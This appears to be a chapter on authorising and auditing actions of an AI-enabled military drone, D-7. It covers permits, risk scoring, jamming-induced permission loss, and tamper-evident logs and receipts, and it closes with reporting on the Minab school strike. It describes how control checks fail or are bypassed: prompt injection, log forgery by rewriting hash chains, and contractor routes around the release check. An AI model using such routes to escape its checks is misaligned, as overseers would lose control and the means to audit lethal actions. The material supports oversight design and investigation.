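On D-7, the release mechanism should make the final check, but the approval record belongs to headquarters and the mechanism cannot lock it. Santos-Grueiro handles separate owners with a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. A reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn. If it lasts ten seconds and both clocks are within half a second of the true time, D-7 could release the munition up to 11 seconds after headquarters issued the permit, even if the major had cancelled the strike in the meantime. The checking software added less than a millisecond on average, so the delay is no reason to leave it out.

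In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar single-use permit for agents that obtain cloud computers and credentials. The system checks the permit again as the action takes effect, and never treats missing or ambiguous evidence as permission. In a staged test, it blocked unauthorised starts in all 16 unsafe cases and let both harmless cases finish.

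These results carry over only partly to a weapon. A database can lock a record while changing it, but the street can change at any time. The bus can pull up a tenth of a second after the last camera frame, or while the munition is falling. The method also works only if issuers are honest and the policy lists every relevant fact. If no rule mentions bystanders, the final check will pass even when the camera shows the bus.

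### A purpose that no attribute records

The twenty photographs of the checkpoint would pass all these checks, because the facts about each picture are correct. Wei and Xiong propose judging requests by their effects as well. Each tool would come with an effect contract, a signed list of everything a particular call might cause, including disclosures to third parties. The enforcement point would permit the call only if the task's grant covered the whole list.

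For example, D-7 could work out the bridge's strength on board, or it could send its pictures to a contractor's online service. A permission to "analyse images" covers both. A grant that allows disclosure only to the captain rules out the online service, and a hidden instruction in a document cannot widen that grant. Wei and Xiong also rank effects by whether anyone can undo them. Disclosures, payments and physical actions that have no practical remedy would need fresh human approval.

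When harm builds up, the system has to keep a running total for each person across tasks. Otherwise, if each task allows five minutes of filming, someone can split the surveillance of a checkpoint into six tasks and collect half an hour of footage.

All of this depends on correct effect contracts. Wei and Xiong prove results about their model but have not measured a deployed system. For an outside company's service, somebody has to assemble the contract from documentation and observed behaviour, and an error in it produces no warning. A contract will list "reveals when the guards change" only if its author thought of that effect. A limit of ten pictures would interrupt the surveillance, but also a legitimate survey of a bridge with twelve supports. Software can count the pictures, but a person who knows the mission has to ask why D-7 is requesting them.

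### Every condition or a total score

The PDP often has several doubtful facts at once and must combine them. One method makes each condition mandatory. The other gives each risk a value from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

```
Mandatory conditions:  permit if every condition holds
Risk score:            permit if  w1*r1 + w2*r2 + w3*r3 < threshold
```

In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) criticises the use of the second method for consequential actions. A software company's introductory example uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. It would let through a message 85% likely to be a request for passwords, because 0.45 × 0.85 is 0.38, below the threshold.

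Suppose D-7 applied the same numbers to its position, its track of the radar and its link to the major. With mandatory conditions, each risk must be zero in this example:

| Situation | Position risk | Track risk | Link risk | Score | Risk score | Mandatory conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Permit | Permit |
| Position known to be false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Permit | Deny |
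| The same, with a weak link | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | Permit | Deny |
| Position false and track stale | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | Deny | Deny |

In the second row, D-7 may release a munition even though its estimate of its own position is certainly wrong. A fresh track and a good link have compensated for the false position, although in reality they cannot.

Lowering the threshold fixes this. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no risks that can each occur alone, the two methods agree in every case if and only if the threshold is above zero and no higher than the smallest weight. A lone failure scores its own weight, so a threshold of 0.25 catches even the one with the smallest weight. But the weights then no longer affect any decision, and the score is only a more complicated way to write mandatory conditions.

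The experiment covered 174 constructed code changes, half of them harmless. Of the 63 that the system should have blocked, the example score let through 56 and the mandatory conditions let through none. The score also let through all 24 that needed human review, while the mandatory conditions let through seven of them until Zabolotnii improved the detectors using the same cases. A score tuned with hindsight did exactly as well as the mandatory conditions.

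A model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the detectors. On these, the mandatory conditions and the tuned score each let through 35 of 79 faulty changes. Excluding cases outside the detectors' scope, each still let through 16 of 62. Neither method can act on a fault that no detector reports, so D-7 gains little from a strict rule about its position if nothing on board can detect a false position.

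Mandatory conditions can also block valid actions, a problem the experiment barely measured. If D-7 has ten conditions and each wrongly fails 2% of the time, independently of the others, the drone will refuse 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of valid actions. That would be tolerable for releasing a munition but annoying for using a camera. A score is still useful for deciding which of several permitted targets to inspect first.

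### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

Strict conditions create another problem when the evidence keeps changing. Suppose D-7 may release its munition only while it has a link to the major. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) describes software that halts when it cannot establish authority and resumes once it can. With an unsteady link, D-7 would repeatedly gain and lose permission. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping" in his August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute.

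His answer is quick loss and slow recovery. In the following timeline, the slow rule requires 20 seconds of unbroken contact:

| Seconds | Link | Immediate return | Slow return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | Up | Permitted | Permitted |
| 10–18 | Down | Refused | Refused |
| 18–22 | Up | Permitted | Refused |
| 22–30 | Down | Refused | Refused |
| 30–34 | Up | Permitted | Refused |
| 34–42 | Down | Refused | Refused |
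| 42–62 | Up | Permitted | Refused |
| 62–90 | Up | Permitted | Permitted |

The immediate rule changes D-7's permission six times and the slow rule twice. Under the immediate rule, an enemy who controls the jammer also chooses when the two four-second periods of permission occur, and could time one for when a decoy is in view. The slow rule removes both periods but leaves D-7 without permission for 20 more seconds after the link recovers.

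Engineers have long used such delays to stop thermostats and other controllers from switching back and forth. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites Hespanha and Morse's 1999 result that a system switching between individually stable settings remains stable if it stays long enough in each on average. This result supports using the delay to prevent repeated switching, but not to check whether the evidence is true. A steady false position passes a 20-second test, so Oktenli also suggests confirmation from an independent source or fresh input from an operator.

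The article lets recovery time vary by weapon. A short-range defence against a mass attack may have only seconds, while a munition near civilians can wait. For each type of action, designers would declare what must be true before the machine may perform it and what restores the permission. The restored permission would be tied to the evidence behind it, so if the target track or the software version changed before the strike, D-7 would need a new decision. Testers would then attack the sensors and plot the machine's permissions second by second. The article argues for this process but reports no trial of it.

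### Jamming to create a safe area

If a weapon loses permission when its link or navigation fails, an enemy can protect itself by jamming continuously. This is a practical problem. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none.

Slow recovery even lets the enemy block permission with less jamming. D-7 needs 20 clear seconds to regain permission, so a jammer that transmits for one second in every 20 can block it indefinitely. Under the immediate rule, the same jammer would remove permission only 5% of the time.

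A less brittle rule could require 18 good seconds out of the last 20. D-7 would then regain permission immediately after an isolated one-second pulse, but in the timeline above it would still wait until second 60. To keep D-7 from regaining permission, the jammer would have to transmit for more than two seconds in every 20, which uses more power and gives D-7's side more signal for locating it.

Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that keeping full permission on bad evidence only "converts uncertainty into permission". His remedy is the planned floor of lesser permissions. D-7 should lose only those that depend on the failed evidence:

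| What has failed | D-7 loses | D-7 keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite position | Release, and photographs restricted to area B | Flying home by compass, relaying messages |
| Link to the major | Release | Photographing, following the radar, flying home |
| Fresh track of the radar | Release | Searching for the radar, photographing, flying home |

The radar is still safe from the munition in all three rows, but the floor makes the shelter less useful because in two of them D-7 keeps watching and can direct others to the radar later. Oktenli would also keep some types of target eligible if several independent onboard sensors agree. This is reasonable for a radar whose own transmissions identify it, but much riskier for an ordinary truck.

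### Which checks researchers have evaluated

The May 2026 review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* covers checks on robots, vehicles and drones whose movements a learned model proposes. It defines a silent failure as an authorised action that was in fact unacceptable or lacked sufficient evidence, while the machine carried on as normal.

Its example is a warehouse robot with an out-of-date map. The robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.95 metres to stop. A pallet blocks its view, so it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The instruction to fetch a pallet is harmless, so it passes a check on its wording. The motor controller accepts the speed because the old map shows open space, so only a check on the map itself would stop the robot.

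That is also the check with the thinnest evidence behind it:

| Check | What researchers have shown | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the instruction harmful? | RoboGuard, a filter for robots that use language models, cut unsafe actions from 92% to below 2.5% in its own tests | Whether a harmless instruction leads to a safe movement |
| Does the movement respect physical limits? | Mathematical guarantees, if the position and the model of the machine are right | What happens when they are wrong |
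| Are the sensor data unusual? | Benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar or corrupted data | How much doubt is too much for a particular action |
| Is the fallback safe? | Methods for switching to a trusted backup controller | How to compare stopping, changing the action and asking a human |

The review, which reports no experiment of its own, found no evaluation that covered the whole path from sensor to action. Some newer work fills small parts of this gap. The swarm simulation refused missions when sensors disagreed, and Santos-Grueiro tested the final check, though only on software. The evaluation in *The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI* still does not cover whether the sensors' statements were correct.

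Future tests should also record when each refusal occurs. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* proposes measuring the share of invalid actions that a check interrupts, and separately the share it interrupts in time. If D-7's software rejected 95 of 100 invalid releases, but 15 of the rejections came after the munition had left, the overall rate would be 95% and the in-time rate 80%. The tests would also need to count wrongly blocked actions, since a drone that refused everything would score 100% on both measures.

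## Proving afterwards who authorised an action

Suppose a staff officer, sorting D-7's pictures the next morning, finds one from 14:12 that shows the village outside area B. An investigator now has five questions:

1. Who granted the authority for this photograph?
2. Were they entitled to grant it?
3. Which policy and which facts did the PDP use?
4. What did D-7 actually do?
5. Could D-7 have taken the picture without the check?

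The investigator doesn't yet know that jamming had shifted D-7's reported position by two kilometres, or that the major closed area B at 14:12:00, D-7 took the picture at 14:12:20, and the new status reached D-7 at 14:12:50.

### The audit record, field by field

A log line reading "14:12, D-7, photograph, permit" would be almost useless here. A fuller entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the photograph | What it helps establish |
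| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | D-7, software build 31 | Which machine asked, and what it was running |
| Request | Photograph, with the aim point's coordinates | What D-7 wanted to do |
| Authority | The captain's token and the major's grant, both in full | Who granted the authority |
| Posts | That morning's list of officers and keys | Whether they were entitled to |
| Policy | Version 12 and its hash | Which rules applied |
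| Position | Inside area B; navigation receiver, 14:12:19 | What the PDP believed, and why |
| Status of area B | Open; headquarters, 13:58 | The same |
| Decision | Permit, under rule 1 | What the PDP answered |
| Time | 14:12:20, possibly 30 seconds out | When, roughly |
| Link and signature | Hash of the previous entry, signed with the PDP's key | Whether anyone has altered the log |

The source and time of each fact explain most of this case, though they are easy to leave out. The status was 14 minutes old, and the position came from a single receiver. *Provable Authority* also proposes recording when each fact took effect and what its source does not prove.

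The entry records nothing after the decision, and a PDP can permit a photograph that the camera then fails to take. The camera should therefore keep its own log of each image. Liu and colleagues, studying when a revocation is complete, similarly checked files and databases directly instead of trusting the enforcement points' replies. In their monitor, a late confirmation cannot erase a violation already observed. If D-7's camera confirms at 14:20 that it has applied the closure, the picture from 14:12:20 still counts as a violation.

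The log should also record refused requests. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) requires this because an agent under prompt injection tends to make unusual requests that the check refuses. If the log showed five refused requests for pictures of a clinic, all made just after D-7 read a contractor's report, the investigator would have a good place to start.

### A chain of three entries

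A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so its own hash depends on everything earlier. Here are three entries with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14:05:00, photograph of the bridge, permit | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:12:20, the photograph in question, permit | 7c1e | a904 |
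| 3 | 14:13:10, photograph, deny, area B closed | a904 | 52db |

If somebody deletes entry 2, entry 3 still refers to a904, which no longer matches any entry. If they change "permit" to "deny" in entry 2, its hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 3.

A more careful forger deletes entry 2 and then rewrites entry 3 to follow 7c1e, which gives it a new hash, say e61f. The two remaining entries then fit together. If the entries carry signatures, the forger also needs D-7's key, but a forger inside the organisation may have it. The reliable protection is for somebody else to hold the old hash. If D-7 had sent 52db to headquarters at 14:13, headquarters could detect the forgery because e61f doesn't match it. A real hash is commonly 32 bytes, small enough to send over even a poor radio link.

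An append-only log builds on this. It accepts new entries but offers no way to change old ones, and outside observers can check that each version extends the last. Nelson recommends an independently monitored log because a chain alone does not reveal whether someone has cut off its end or shown different versions to different people.

| What went wrong | Does the log reveal it? |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody changed or removed entry 2 | Yes, unless they also rewrote everything after it |
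| Somebody rewrote the chain or cut off its end | Only if an outsider holds a later hash |
| D-7 took a picture and never logged it | No |
| The navigation receiver supplied a false position | No, the log preserves the false position faithfully |
| A thief signed entries with D-7's key | No, they look genuine |

Comparing the log with other evidence helps with the last three. If the camera's shutter counter has advanced by 41 and the PDP's log contains 40 permits, one picture has no matching permit and needs explaining.

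### Receipts before and after the action

A log is weaker evidence when the people under investigation keep it. Nelson's answer is a receipt that the person delegating authority signs before the agent starts. For D-7 it would work like this:

1. The staff who run D-7's software show the captain the instructions they plan to give it, with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time window.
2. The captain signs all of this, including a hash of the instructions.
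3. An append-only log stores the receipt and returns a timestamp and proof of storage.
4. D-7 may act only once that proof exists. Before each action it checks, among other things, that its current instructions still match the hash.

If a technician adds "and the clinic" to the instructions at 14:03, the hashes no longer match and D-7 must refuse to act. The investigator can also establish what the captain signed without relying on the staff's account.

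That receipt covers a whole flight. Schrock's *EP Authorization Receipts* proposes a narrower one, in which a named approver signs one exact action and the signature works only once, as the munition requires. *Provable Authority* uses the same idea for payments, because a company can properly approve a payment on screen and then send a file that doesn't match. The approver signs a hash of the payee, the amount and other details.

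Other receipts come after the decision. Farley describes a signed record of who made an access decision, about which resource, with what result and when. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, proposes a receipt for each step of a delegation chain, showing which server added each agent. This should make it harder to falsify the list of earlier agents in an exchanged token.

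All four drafts are individual submissions to the IETF, which has not endorsed them. The records they describe are evidence only of approvals and decisions, so the investigator still needs the camera's log to learn whether the shutter opened.

### Running the decision again

If the PDP always gives the same answer to the same input, the investigator can repeat its decision. Fatmi (2026) builds a checking system around this property in *Faramesh*. It first converts each request to a standard form, so that requests that differ only in field order produce the same hash. It then records that hash, the policy version, a hash of the system's state, the decision, the time and the previous entry's hash.

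For the picture of the village, the investigator could run the request three times under policy version 12:

| Run | Position and aim point | Status of area B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As recorded | Inside | Open | Permit |
| With the true position | Outside | Open | Not applicable, so the camera stays shut |
| With the major's update | Inside | Closed | Deny |

The PDP applied its rules correctly, but two of the facts it used were wrong, and correcting either one would have prevented the photograph. An investigator can also test a proposed policy on old requests in this way to see which past actions it would have blocked.

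The method requires D-7 to keep the actual positions and statuses, because a hash of the state shows whether somebody has altered a stored copy but cannot recreate it. The conversion to a standard form must also preserve differences that matter. If it rounded coordinates to a hundredth of a degree, about 1.1 kilometres from north to south, requests involving the bridge and a clinic 500 metres away could become identical.

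Replay also explains only the PDP's decision. A language model may respond differently to the same input on a second run, so rerunning it may not show why D-7 requested the picture. To find out, the investigator would need at least the text the model was given.

Fatmi tested the system on one workstation. Ten thousand repetitions of a request all produced the same hash, and the median time to record a decision was 0.7 milliseconds. Recording time is therefore a poor reason for not keeping such records, although a drone's computer may be slower.

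### Records that arrive late

While D-7 is out of contact, it can't send its entries to a log or get the time from anyone else. Nelson's draft fits this situation badly because it requires an outside service to timestamp every log entry. The captain could get a timestamp for the receipt before take-off, but D-7 could not get one for a photograph taken behind a hill. The draft allows software to mark a local time as unverified, but in real use a verifier must then treat that time as insufficient evidence of when somebody gave the authorisation.

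The draft also recommends tolerating clock differences of up to five minutes. If an order ends at 14:30, a verifier could accept requests until 14:35 by its own clock, which is a long extension for a half-hour flight. More usefully, an issuer can mark a receipt as invalid offline, which would suit the munition.

D-7's clock read 14:12:20, but if it was 30 seconds fast, the PDP gave its permit at 14:11:50, before the major closed area B. Messages from other machines can establish the order of events. Suppose entry 2 contains the signed heartbeat that the captain's tablet sent at 14:12:10. D-7 cannot have written the entry before then, so the permit came after the closure. If the tablet received the entry's hash at 14:12:30, D-7 must have written the entry by then.

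This fails if the tablet signed its heartbeats in advance, as it might before a planned disconnection. And if D-7 was behind a hill from 14:10 to 14:40, the same reasoning leaves a half-hour gap that includes the closure. The finding should then be that nobody can tell which came first.

A captured drone is worse, because whoever has it may have its keys. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a partial remedy in the late 1990s. After each entry, the machine replaces its logging key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An enemy who captures D-7 at 14:20 gets the current key but cannot work backwards to the one from 14:12, and so cannot forge a replacement for entry 2. The enemy can still destroy the log, or add false entries after 14:20. Headquarters knows the first key and can compute all the others, so a sceptical ally could object that headquarters might have forged the entries.

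Late entries shouldn't overwrite a report that investigators have already closed. *Provable Authority* seals the final record of a transaction and puts later events in a linked supplement. For D-7, a supplement would separate what headquarters knew on the evening of the flight from what it learned when the drone's memory turned up a week later.

### What coalition partners may see

Suppose the village lies in an ally's sector. The ally wants evidence that somebody authorised the flight, but the major doesn't want to reveal the rest of the plan or how well D-7's sensors work.

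One solution is to add a long random number to each entry, give the ally only the hash of the result, and reveal the entry if a dispute arises. Without the random number, an ally who knows or can guess the rest of an entry could work out the position it records. If area B is two kilometres square and the log records positions to the nearest ten metres, there are only 200 × 200 = 40,000 possible positions. The ally can hash all 40,000 versions of the entry in well under a second and see which one matches.

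Hashing each field separately, with its own random number, lets the major reveal some fields and withhold others. The ally could see that a named officer authorised a photograph at 14:12 without seeing the drone's position. *Provable Authority* describes a similar arrangement for delegations, in which a partner sees only the part of a delegate's authority that it needs to rely on. That design is for payments and would need testing before a coalition depended on it.

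Even a log of hashes leaks information. An observer who sees forty new entries in a minute could infer that an operation has started, so the staff might have to send entries in batches of constant size, padded with dummy entries. Receipts for every step of a delegation chain also reveal part of the command structure.

Selective disclosure also lets the major withhold the one field that shows a mistake. The partners could agree before the operation which fields each must reveal after an incident. The ally can then tell if the major withholds a required field, even though it can't read that field.

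### Authorised to act and able to act

The fifth question was whether D-7 could have taken the picture without the check. No log entry can rule this out, because an action that bypasses the check may leave no entry. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a method for examining the system itself. The method is to separate permission to perform an action from the power to make it happen, and look for the smallest groups with that power.

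Take the release of D-7's payload, which only the major may authorise. Suppose D-7 accepts orders signed by the major or the captain, and that a contractor maintains its software:

| Smallest group able to cause a release | How | Authorised? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The major | Signs an order | Yes |
| The policy editor and the captain | The editor adds the captain to rule 3 and deletes rule 4, and the captain signs an order | No |
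| The contractor | Installs software that opens the release mechanism without a check | No |

Wu and colleagues include updates, recovery procedures and maintenance access in the analysis, because an audit of signed orders alone would miss a contractor with such access. They also count components under common control as one party. If a contractor can update both the policy decision point and the release mechanism, separating the two doesn't protect against that contractor.

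Their main worked example is a protocol from Havenlon, their employer. The normal route to an action requires five independently controlled parties to take part, but replacing a certificate opens a route that requires only three. They leave open whether a deployed system has other routes. Finding out is the hardest part of the method, because analysts can only list the routes they think of.

Testing for bypasses can also give confusing results. Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly got past the check. But Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's own definition means that about seven in 10,000 attempted actions went ahead without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced deliberately, but an investigator would want to examine them.

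Wu and colleagues treat control of the evidence as a separate power, which includes producing, vouching for, preserving and suppressing records, and deciding which account is official. If the contractor can both open the release mechanism and update the logging software, it controls the evidence about a release for which it would be the main suspect.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

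News reports agree that old data contributed to the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) summarises a New York Times report that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the naval base that American forces were attacking. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

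The role of AI is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, to identify priority targets in the campaign. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for this strike. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had found that excessive use of Maven contributed to the strike, alongside faulty intelligence and old images, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

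Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly, according to The New York Times (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a June interview that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying "a human made that final call, not Claude".

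Much of this comes from anonymous officials. The published accounts do not establish who approved the target, what Maven showed them or whether they saw a warning. They also do not show that better records would have prevented the strike. A lack of records may not explain the silence, since an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

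Even if Amodei is right about the final call, it may be unclear what the person making it knew. A system can record some circumstances of an approval, such as the image on the screen and its date, any warnings the officer dismissed, and the time between display and signature. For a strike by D-7, the record might show that the major had that morning's picture of the radar on screen for 40 seconds before approving, but not whether the major studied it.
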